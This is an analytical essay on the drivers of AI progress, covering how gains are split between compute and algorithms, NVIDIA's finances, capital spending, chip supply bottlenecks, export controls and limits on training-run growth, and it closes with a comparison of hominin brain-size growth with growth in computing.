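When compute and algorithms improve together, researchers usually estimate the effect of compute and credit the remainder to algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this with how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists call that remainder the Solow residual. In AI, the calculation is

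effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new model uses 10 times as much compute as an old one but performs as well as the old method would with 30 times as much, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues applied a version of this method to hundreds of models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, and that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Training compute in the study grew by a factor of about 10 million.

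The 2025 study repeats the exercise with the capability scale. Its formula is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, with four models in each, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Improvements in algorithms therefore did as much each year as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

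On this scale, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 a year. Adding the 0.30 from algorithms gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 a year by which the best models improved. This agreement does not test the method, because b is defined as whatever improvement compute does not explain.

The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k, the effect of compute, because a smaller k attributes more of the total progress to algorithms. With k from Llama 2 (0.20), algorithms improved 4× a year, and with k from Llama 3.1 (0.12), they improved 20×. The overall range is 1× to 50×. Twelve models from one company are a weak basis for a claim about the whole industry, and Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but cannot explain it.

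Cunningham and colleagues take k to be about 6.5 ECI points per unit of ln(compute), based on a comparison of many unrelated models. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 10.5 points a year, three quarters of the 14-point pace. But the models with more compute are mostly newer and also have better algorithms, so this value probably includes some of the effect of the algorithms.

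A related bias affects the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a note by Parker Whitfill (2025), who argues that a model's compute is correlated with its measured efficiency, and that correcting for this may reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

Researchers can avoid k by fixing one performance target and measuring how the training needed to reach it falls over time. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7× a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Both figures are for small models that developers have long since surpassed.

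With an estimate of algorithmic progress, the growth of effective compute can be divided by logarithms, as with spending and chips above. If algorithms improve 3× a year and compute grows 5×, compute's share is

ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 ÷ 2.71 = 59%

Part of that share comes from higher spending. The last column isolates the contribution of better chips by replacing ln 5 in the numerator with ln 1.49, the growth in performance per dollar.

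| Algorithmic progress per year | Source | Share from compute | Share from better price-performance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Ho and colleagues, lower limit | 100% | 25% |
| 3× | 2024 estimate | 59% | 15% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 47% | 12% |
| 50× | Ho and colleagues, upper limit | 29% | 7% |

On either central estimate, compute accounts for about half of the growth and better price-performance for less than a sixth. The periods do not match exactly, since the 3× rate covers 2012 to 2023 and the fivefold growth in compute starts in 2020. These are shares of the growth in effective compute, and they would apply to ability only if algorithms and compute were interchangeable at every scale.

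The remainder attributed to algorithms also includes gains from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues quote an essay by Beren Millidge (2025), who believes that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, Hanson's point about knowledge applies to today's language models too.

### Undoing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained small language models to find out which improvements make up the remainder. They ran ablation experiments, removing one improvement and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. One of the group, Neil Thompson, had also worked on the 2024 estimate.

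The group tested new rules for combining numbers inside the network, new ways of encoding each token's position in the text, and better procedures for adjusting the parameters. Most of these improvements were small, saving less than half the compute. They also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over older networks, but a model with all of them needed only 7.9 times less compute. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better data (3×) and better division of text into tokens (1.6×) brings the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

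The group found most of the missing gain in changes that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at sizes from 1.6 million to between 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted the curve

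loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

to each, where C is again training compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for Transformers built in the style of 2017 and 0.093 for modern ones. The improvements since 2017 had hardly changed the exponent, while the move away from LSTMs had changed it a lot.

Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. To match a 2017-style Transformer that used compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.33. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is therefore proportional to C^0.33, which roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. A researcher testing both designs with little compute could easily have underestimated the Transformer.

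The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also pays off mainly at large scale. By the group's formula, it saves a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, compared with almost 40 at the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the earlier example. At the 2023 level, the gains since the LSTM are as follows:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the logarithmic gain |
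|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, slower than the 2024 estimate. If algorithms improved at that rate and compute grew 5× a year, compute's share would be 68%.

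These figures rely on a very long extrapolation. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token, the group's largest Transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, some 65,000 times less than the 2023 level. If the true gap between the exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even assuming that the curves are right at 10^16 FLOP. The two large changes still make up most of the gain across that range. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, which might have done better with as much study. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

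If the results hold, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the amount of compute and on the algorithm used as the baseline. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law delivers in ten years. To show the effect of the baseline, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series' algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary Transformers. Because every model in the series is built in the same way, the 63% comes entirely from larger training runs.

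### When compute and algorithms depend on each other

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, and they illustrate the consequence with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. With T = 10, raising A from 10 to 100 achieves nothing. If T then also rises to 100, capability increases from 100 to 10,000.

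The share of that hundredfold gain credited to compute depends on the order of the calculation, even though the start and end points are the same. If the algorithms improve first, the later increase in compute brings the whole gain and gets 100% of the credit. If compute increases first, it brings a tenfold gain and the algorithms then bring another, so each gets 50%.

The same ambiguity affects the real figures. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend of 4.1× annual growth in notable models' compute, which implies a 1.3-million-fold increase from about 10^16 FLOP in 2013 to 1.3 × 10^22 in 2023. With their 3,360-fold gain from algorithms, effective compute rose about 4.4 billion-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would have needed. If we add compute first and algorithms second, compute accounts for 63% of the logarithmic gain. If we add algorithms first, they provide only a 20-fold gain at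 the 2013 level of compute, and compute accounts for 87%. If better chips supplied about a quarter of the growth in compute, they account for between 15% and 21% of the logarithmic gain.

Compute also influenced the algorithms in ways that such a division doesn't capture. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. A FLOP count doesn't reflect this advantage, and researchers might not have valued it on other hardware. Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments.

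Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because compute was growing. When compute is scarce, researchers have little reason to look for methods that help only in very large training runs, and they can't test whether those methods work. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have worked on getting more from small runs instead, as some university groups do today.

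This reply weakens any estimate of what AI would have achieved without the growth in compute. The 20-fold figure measures how much the algorithms that researchers invented would have helped at the compute level of 2013. It leaves out the algorithms they would have invented if compute had stayed at that level, so it may understate how far AI could have come with less hardware. McCarthy's claim that good enough programs could do without faster machines remains untested, because researchers have had faster machines almost every year since 1990. For a short interruption in compute growth, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate seems the better guide, since researchers would need time to find methods suited to smaller runs.

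## Who paid for the chips and what limits their supply

AI researchers kept getting faster machines largely because people who played video games had paid for their development. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* lists $2.8 billion in revenue from gaming in the year to January 2016 and only $339 million from data centres, although AlexNet had won its competition more than three years earlier. NVIDIA kept about 56% of its revenue after production costs. If every product earned that margin, gaming contributed about $1.58 billion and data centres $190 million towards operating expenses of $2.06 billion, which include the cost of designing chips.

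### How games made a research tool cheap

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or ten million of them. To break even, it has to charge

price per chip = design cost ÷ number sold + production cost

If a chip costs $500 million to design and $100 to make, a company that sells only to 10,000 researchers has to charge $50,100 per chip to break even. If it also sells to ten million gamers, it can charge about $150. Researchers got lower prices because they could use the same chips as gamers. The GTX 280 that the Stanford group tested in 2009 and the two GPUs used to train AlexNet were all gaming cards.

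Software has the same cost structure, since NVIDIA could write CUDA once and supply it with every card. CUDA brought in little money for years. NVIDIA lost $68 million in its 2010 fiscal year, then earned $253 million on revenue of $3.54 billion the following year. Its income statements list research and development as a single item, so we can't tell from them what CUDA cost or whether it contributed to the loss. But nine years after CUDA's launch, data centres accounted for only 7% of revenue, and some of that came from graphics for remote desktops. This figure probably understates CUDA's value to NVIDIA, because a gaming card bought by a researcher would normally have counted as gaming revenue.

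NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 145% to $830 million in the year to January 2017. The company credited AI with this growth in its annual report, but also mentioned cloud and virtualised computing in its financial commentary.

Cryptocurrency miners also bought GPUs. Miners compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the only way to find one is to try enormous numbers of candidates. Each trial is independent, so the work suits GPUs. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reports $550 million in revenue from processors made specially for mining, about 2% of the year's total. Miners bought gaming cards too, but NVIDIA wrote that it had "limited visibility" into how many. To keep cards available for gamers, NVIDIA reduced the mining speed of nearly all the desktop gaming cards it was then shipping.

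NVIDIA's gaming revenue rose 61% that year and fell 27% the next, to $9.1 billion (NVIDIA, 2023). Ethereum, the main currency people mined on GPUs, ended mining in September 2022, which probably explains part of the fall. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, instead spoke of a "post-pandemic downturn" in gaming. Mining therefore helped pay for GPU design for a time, though the amount is unknown, and miners competed with researchers for the same cards.

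Data centre revenue overtook gaming revenue in the same year and reached $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The table's figure for the year to January 2023 is an upper limit, equal to total revenue minus revenue from the other markets NVIDIA reported.

| Year to January | Gaming (billion dollars) | Data centres (billion dollars) | Total revenue (billion dollars) | Data-centre share |
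|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 12% |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 40% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 39% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | at most 15.5 | 27.0 | at most 57% |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 90% |

NVIDIA's gaming revenue grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2026, while its data-centre revenue grew 89% a year. In 2026 the company spent $18.5 billion on research and development, which was more than its gaming revenue, so AI customers now pay for most GPU design.

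NVIDIA's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest reported quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Data centres had brought in $51.2 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and NVIDIA (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

Gamers once made low prices possible, but AI customers do not get them. Production costs fell from 44% of NVIDIA's revenue in the year to January 2016 to 25% in the latest quarter, so customers now pay about four times what the products cost to make. NVIDIA can charge this much because buyers want more chips than it can supply.

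### The largest buyers

Four American companies run many of the world's largest data centres. Each publishes guidance on its capital spending, which is money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared their guidance for 2026 at the start of the year and in October:

| Company | Guidance in January (billion dollars) | Guidance in October (billion dollars) |
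|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | more than 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | more than 640 | 720–740 |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same October figures for Amazon and Microsoft. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

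Only part of this money buys AI chips. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the quarter. Google put about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. NVIDIA's sales to the largest cloud operators were $60.1 billion in its latest quarter, equal to about 29% of what the four companies spent, although the two quarters are a month apart. Higher prices also explain some of the increase in spending. In April, Meta raised its spending guidance partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

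The companies have been paying mainly out of profits from their other businesses, and that money is running low. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion, though its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Google has also committed to $924 billion in future purchases, which will be hard to reduce if AI earns less than expected.

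NVIDIA now supports some of its customers with financial guarantees. It could owe up to $118 billion under them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of that, $105 billion is for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. The guarantees help get data centres built, but they also make some of the demand for NVIDIA's chips depend on NVIDIA's own credit. If AI revenue fell short, the company could lose sales and have to pay out on the guarantees at the same time.

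### From a silicon wafer to a working data centre

NVIDIA designs chips but has other companies make them. In the year to January 2026, it spent $6.0 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets, less than 3% of its revenue. To sell more GPUs, it needs its suppliers to build more factories.

Production starts with wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, on which the Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits of NVIDIA's largest chips. The number of complete dies that fit on a wafer is roughly

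dies = πr² ÷ S − 2πr ÷ √(2S)

where r is the wafer's radius and S is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that the equipment can print, the formula gives 88 − 24, or about 64. A Blackwell GPU needs two dies, so one wafer yields at most 32 GPUs, and a million GPUs require more than 31,000 wafers.

Defects reduce the share of dies that work. If TSMC's process left an average of one defect in every ten square centimetres, only 45% (e^(−0.8)) of these large dies would be free of defects. NVIDIA can still sell many of the others by switching off the faulty units. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that smaller dies generally have fewer defects, so making dies larger for speed means that fewer of them work. AI chips also compete with phone and computer processors for TSMC's most advanced production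 lines, and building a new factory takes years.

A packaging plant then mounts the dies and their memory on a shared piece of silicon and attaches it to a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because they can waste good dies and memory. Packaging was the main shortage during the first rush for H100s. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that packaging capacity was short, rather than the chips themselves. NVIDIA has since added suppliers. Tom's Hardware lists new or newly disclosed agreements with SPIL and Amkor for packaging and with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Kinsus, Ibiden and Unimicron, most of which make substrates.

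HBM, the fast memory beside the GPU, comes from three large manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They also make ordinary memory for phones and computers in many of the same factories. Demand for HBM grows with both the number of GPUs and the amount of memory on each one. In April 2026, Samsung's Kim Jaejune expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026).

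Finished GPUs need a building with cooling, network cables and a power connection. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Owners must therefore commit money long before they know how much computing power they will need. Fitzgerald describes two projects, in Texas and Louisiana, that will cost about $41 billion and on which Meta will start paying rent only in 2028 and 2029.

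Electric power may be the hardest of these inputs to expand quickly. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. NVIDIA's B300 draws about 1,100 watts, so a gigawatt could run about 900,000 of them if no power went to cooling or other equipment. Companies now often describe their orders in units of power. In 2025, NVIDIA announced a plan for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems.

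More efficient chips only partly ease the limit set by power supply. Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates imply that the 16-bit speed per watt of the fastest GPUs rose about 55% a year. At that rate, a data centre with a fixed power supply could increase its computing speed by about 55% a year, but only by replacing all its chips every year.

### Which shortage is the worst in late 2026

The scarcest input limits how many GPUs a company can run. Doubling the supply of wafers, for example, would not help if memory makers could not supply more HBM. Reports from October and November 2026 name different inputs as the scarcest.

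Memory appears to limit the supply of chips, based on NVIDIA's accounts. In January 2022, the company had $9 billion in outstanding orders and supply obligations. Its supply and capacity commitments reached $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. NVIDIA attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. It expects to meet $203 billion of the commitments in its next fiscal year.

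These figures may exaggerate the growth in memory supply, because commitments also rise when prices do. NVIDIA is absorbing higher costs on existing orders and expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter. A contract running to 2029 is also better evidence of the shortages NVIDIA fears than of what limits production today. But it gives a memory manufacturer a reason to build a factory that might otherwise stand idle if the boom ended. Colette Kress, who became NVIDIA's interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November 2026, said the company could also pay suppliers in advance to help them expand.

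Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion because outside companies had been late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. "Capacity" could mean buildings, power or installed computers, so the delay does not clearly rule out a shortage of chips.

Other large customers had room for new hardware. NVIDIA's biggest cloud customers brought its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware. They must have had powered buildings ready for at least the first deliveries.

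On this evidence, memory is probably the main bottleneck in making AI chips, while a lack of finished capacity is holding back at least one large buyer. Both can be true because companies face different shortages. The production bottleneck moved from packaging in 2023 to memory in 2026, and it could move again before new memory factories open.

### What export controls change

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the United States government to export the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The rules measure a chip's performance in bit-operations per second, as Epoch AI's measure of price-performance does, and the main threshold is 4.8 quadrillion. An H100 reaches 15.8 quadrillion, while the H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, reaches about 2.4 quadrillion.

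Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that controlled chips are up to 23.6 times as fast as uncontrolled ones, and that a change in policy could cut this gap to 3.54. Both numbers match simple ratios of bit-operations per second:

B300 ÷ H20 = 56 ÷ 2.37 = 23.6

B300 ÷ H200 = 56 ÷ 15.8 = 3.54

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. The smaller gap therefore appears to depend on Chinese customers being able to buy the H200.

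The B300 reaches 56 quadrillion only with 4-bit arithmetic. For a developer who trains at 8 bits, the two gaps shrink to about 15 and 2.3. They shrink further when a model writes text for a few users, because memory bandwidth then limits the speed. The H20 transfers about 4 terabytes per second to and from memory, and the B300 about 8. The controls therefore slow training much more than they slow the use of finished models.

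Del Sozzo and colleagues call the policy change "proposed" in their abstract but describe it as already made in their introduction. In January 2026, the US government agreed to consider licences for chips like the H200 case by case, which allows some sales without guaranteeing any. As of November, NVIDIA was still leaving data-centre chip sales to China out of its revenue forecast, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* describes American restrictions as a continuing obstacle. The forecast does not prove that China received none, because a company may leave out sales it considers uncertain. If few H200s arrive, the gap in practice will remain closer to the larger estimate.

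Export controls probably affect who owns the chips more than how many exist worldwide. As long as demand exceeds supply, NVIDIA can sell other countries the chips it is barred from selling to China.

### Why training runs cannot keep growing fivefold

Epoch AI adds up the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. This total grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's sales data up to the end of 2025 suggest a faster rate of about 3× a year, so growth may have slowed in 2026, after most buyers had switched to Blackwell.

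The training compute of the leading language models has grown 5× a year, twice the yearly growth factor of this new supply. If both trends continue, the share of new computing power that a single run needs will double every year. If that share is 1% of a year's new supply now, it would reach 16% in four years and 100% in less than seven. Starting from 5%, it would reach 100% in 4.3 years.

When sales grow 2.5× a year, all the chips sold in earlier years add up to only two thirds of the latest year's sales, even if none have worn out. The previous year's sales are 40% of the latest year's, sales from the year before that are 16%, and so on.

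The limit is already visible at the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it could perform this much work in 100 days:

(1.5 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) = 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP

That is ten times the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute grows 5× a year, training runs would reach this size in December 2026. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but by then a training run on this trend would take 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Hyperion would need more than seven months to complete it, even if Meta used the site for nothing else.

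Developers can do more training with the chips they have. Training with 8-bit numbers can roughly double the speed, but that is a one-time gain. Linking several sites gives a run more chips, until it uses most of the company's supply. Developers could also shift compute from experiments to final training runs. OpenAI used an estimated 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in 3.3 years, leaving none for testing new methods.

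Longer training runs have so far filled part of the gap. Once runs can't get any longer, a developer with a constant share of the world's new chips could increase its training compute only about as fast as chip supply grows, roughly 2.5× a year.

Power poses a similar problem. If runs stay the same length and chips become 1.55 times as efficient each year, a fivefold annual increase in compute requires 3.2 times as much power each year. At that rate, if a run draws 200 megawatts now, one four years later would draw more than 20 gigawatts, twice the minimum in the plan that NVIDIA and OpenAI announced for all of OpenAI's new systems.

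Money may run out sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5× a year. After four years, a run that now costs $1 billion would cost

$1 billion × 3.5^4 = $150 billion

This is more than Meta plans to invest in 2026. The hardware would cost more than the run, because the cost of a three-month run usually includes only about one sixteenth of the cluster's value. If hardware accounted for the whole $150 billion, the cluster would be worth $2.4 trillion, more than three times what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026. If costs grew at the lower estimate of 2.4× a year, the run would cost $33 billion and the cluster about $530 billion. A few companies might be able to raise that much together, but it would be most of what the four largest buyers now spend in a year.

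Epoch AI is more optimistic, concluding on its dashboard that the trends in training compute, costs and power "appear set to continue through 2030". If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold, then after four years the run would be 625 times as large and the supply 39 times. The run would therefore need a share of the supply 16 times as large as today's. That is possible if today's largest run uses less than about 6% of a year's new computing power, but one developer would then have to buy or borrow nearly all the world's new chips.

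Forecasts for the next year or two suggest continued but slower growth. NVIDIA expects its revenue to rise about 75% in its next fiscal year, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, buyers would get 2.6 times as much computing power as the year before, close to the current growth rate. NVIDIA also plans to change its prices to recover its higher costs, which would reduce that gain. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined capital spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. Training costs have been growing much faster, by 250% a year.

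OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons, a limit that has nothing to do with hardware.

Growth in training compute therefore seems likely to slow towards the growth rate of chip supply before 2030, unless a few developers gain control of a much larger share of the world's chips. Even at 2.5× a year, training compute would double every nine months, much faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

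## How fast brains grew in the fossil record, and how computers compare

The growth of the human brain is the natural counterpart to these computing trends. Brain tissue almost never fossilises, but skulls do, and the volume inside a skull (the endocranial volume) is close to that of the brain it held. Researchers measure it from a cast of the skull's interior or from a CT scan, usually after reconstructing missing pieces. The two methods sometimes give different results. For one skull from Java, a cast gave 870 millilitres and a scan gave 959 (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*).

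The largest combined record of growth in our own lineage comes from Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*. He merged 14 earlier studies of hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Where the studies disagreed about a skull's volume or age, he took the median. The result covers 233 skulls and 3.19 million years. Gingerich fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of volume:

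ln(volume in cm³) = 7.253 − 0.416 × age in millions of years

The line rises from a brain volume of 375 cm³ at the start of the record to 1,412 cm³ today. Brain volume grew by 0.416 natural-log units per million years, so it doubled every 1.67 million years (ln 2 ÷ 0.416), close to Sweeney's figure of two million years.

### How steady the growth was

A single doubling time averages over large changes in the growth rate. When Gingerich averaged the skulls in steps of 100,000 years, he found four phases. Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed roughly level until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. It has shrunk slightly since. If all the growth happened in the two growth phases, which lasted about 1.2 million years in total, brains doubled in size every 620,000 years during those phases.

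The boundaries between the phases are uncertain. The second level phase, for instance, could have ended between 1.1 and 0.4 million years ago. The phases also depend on the size of the time steps. The growth phases look no different from random drift with steps of 50,000 years, and the level phases look no different from it with steps of 200,000 years.

The rate also depends on which skulls are included. Gingerich left out a side branch of hominins with massive teeth and two late species with small brains, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*. By Tattersall and colleagues' figures, these two species had brains of about 512 and 426 millilitres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's 405, and they lived only 300,000 and 100,000 years ago. Leaving them out makes sense for tracing our own ancestry, but the line then follows a branch whose brains ended up large, so it probably shows one of evolution's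 faster periods. A longer record gives a slower rate. The oldest skull that researchers have attributed to a hominin, *Sahelanthropus*, is about seven million years old and held 360 to 370 millilitres. Between then and the last ice age, when *Homo sapiens* had brains of 1,499 millilitres, brain size doubled every 3.4 million years.

Gingerich pooled all the species in his record and ignored body size. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of species and body size in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They had 285 skull volumes but did not know the exact date, body mass or species of every skull, so they built 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and analysed each with a different plausible family tree. Their statistical model distinguishes growth over time within a species from differences between earlier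 and later species.

Brains grew relative to body mass within species. Later species had larger brains than earlier ones, but they also had larger bodies, and there was no separate trend over time between species once the model accounted for body size. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict brain size either. Püschel and colleagues conclude that gradual change within populations can explain the whole increase, and they reject the view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long standstills. They also found that brains grew faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

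Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had already found accelerating growth in brain size after allowing for body mass. Tattersall and colleagues disagree that the growth was gradual. They describe it as highly irregular and count at least three lineages of *Homo* in which it happened independently. They also think paleoanthropologists recognise too few species. If they are right, part of what looks like growth within one species may be one species replacing another.

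These disputes change the comparison with computers by a factor of a few. The doubling times above range from 620,000 years for the growth phases to 3.4 million years for the longest record.

### Moravec's ten million

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Hans Moravec looked at a much longer period and at all animals. He took the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian, the period in which most major animal groups first appear as fossils, and matched their number of neurons with the number of bits that large computers could store. The last column below, which he did not calculate, divides the years evolution took for each step by the years computers took.

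| Animals | Million years ago | Neurons | Computers with a similar number of bits | Ratio for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals | 570 | a few hundred | 1940 | – |
| First vertebrates | 470 | 100,000 | 1955 | 7 million |
| Amphibians | 370 | a few million | 1965 | 10 million |
| Small mammals | 220 | several hundred million | 1985 | 8 million |
| Early primates | about 65 | several billion | 1995 | 16 million |
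| Apes | 30 | 20 billion | 2000 | 7 million |
| Humans | 0 | 100 billion | 2005 (predicted) | 6 million |

A decade of computing thus corresponds to roughly a hundred million years of evolution, the source of Moravec's ratio of ten million. Over the whole table, 570 million years of evolution correspond to 65 years of computing, a ratio of 8.8 million. Going from 300 neurons to 100 billion takes about 28 doublings, so the largest nervous systems doubled every 20 million years and computer memory every 2.3 years.

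A neuron is not equivalent to one bit, but Moravec pointed out that this does not affect his comparison of growth rates. If each neuron were equivalent to 10,000 bits, computers would match each animal several decades later, but they would still gain on evolution at the same rate, as long as memory kept growing as before.

His prediction of one hundred billion bits for 2005 was too early. That is 12.5 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary personal computers did not have until well into the 2010s. Replacing 2005 with 2015 lowers the overall ratio only to 7.6 million. His series also switches from large shared machines to personal computers. The largest machines of 2000 had much more memory than a personal computer, so a series that kept to large machines would have shown faster growth and a higher ratio.

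Moravec's biological figures have a similar inconsistency. He said he was following the largest nervous systems, but also wrote that dinosaurs living alongside the early mammals had several billion neurons. Matching those dinosaurs with the computers of 1995 gives a ratio of 6.4 million up to that point and 22 million afterwards. The overall ratio stays the same because it depends only on the first and last rows.

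The choice to include all animals mattered much more. The size of the largest nervous system in any animal hardly changed for long periods, and human ancestors' brains grew about twelve times faster than that record did. With Gingerich's 1.67 million years in place of 20 million, Moravec's figure of 8.8 million falls to about 730,000. Including all animals is fair for measuring how long evolution took to produce large brains at all, but the human lineage is better for measuring how fast brains grew once selection favoured larger ones.

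### The comparison with current data

Because both quantities grow exponentially, we can divide one growth rate by the other. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, price-performance has risen 49% a year since 2023:

ln 1.49 per year ÷ 0.416 per million years = 0.399 ÷ 0.000000416 = 960,000

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, for which the same division gives a ratio of 3.9 million. The 90% confidence interval for price-performance growth gives ratios from 740,000 to 1.2 million, so the uncertainty about chips is smaller than the uncertainty about which fossils to use.

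Neither price-performance nor training compute is an exact counterpart of brain volume. A larger brain needs more food, so growth in brain volume brings higher energy use, whereas price-performance excludes increases in spending. Training compute is a better match in this respect, since most of its growth came from higher spending. The counterpart to price-performance would be the useful work a brain does per calorie, which cannot be measured from fossil skulls.

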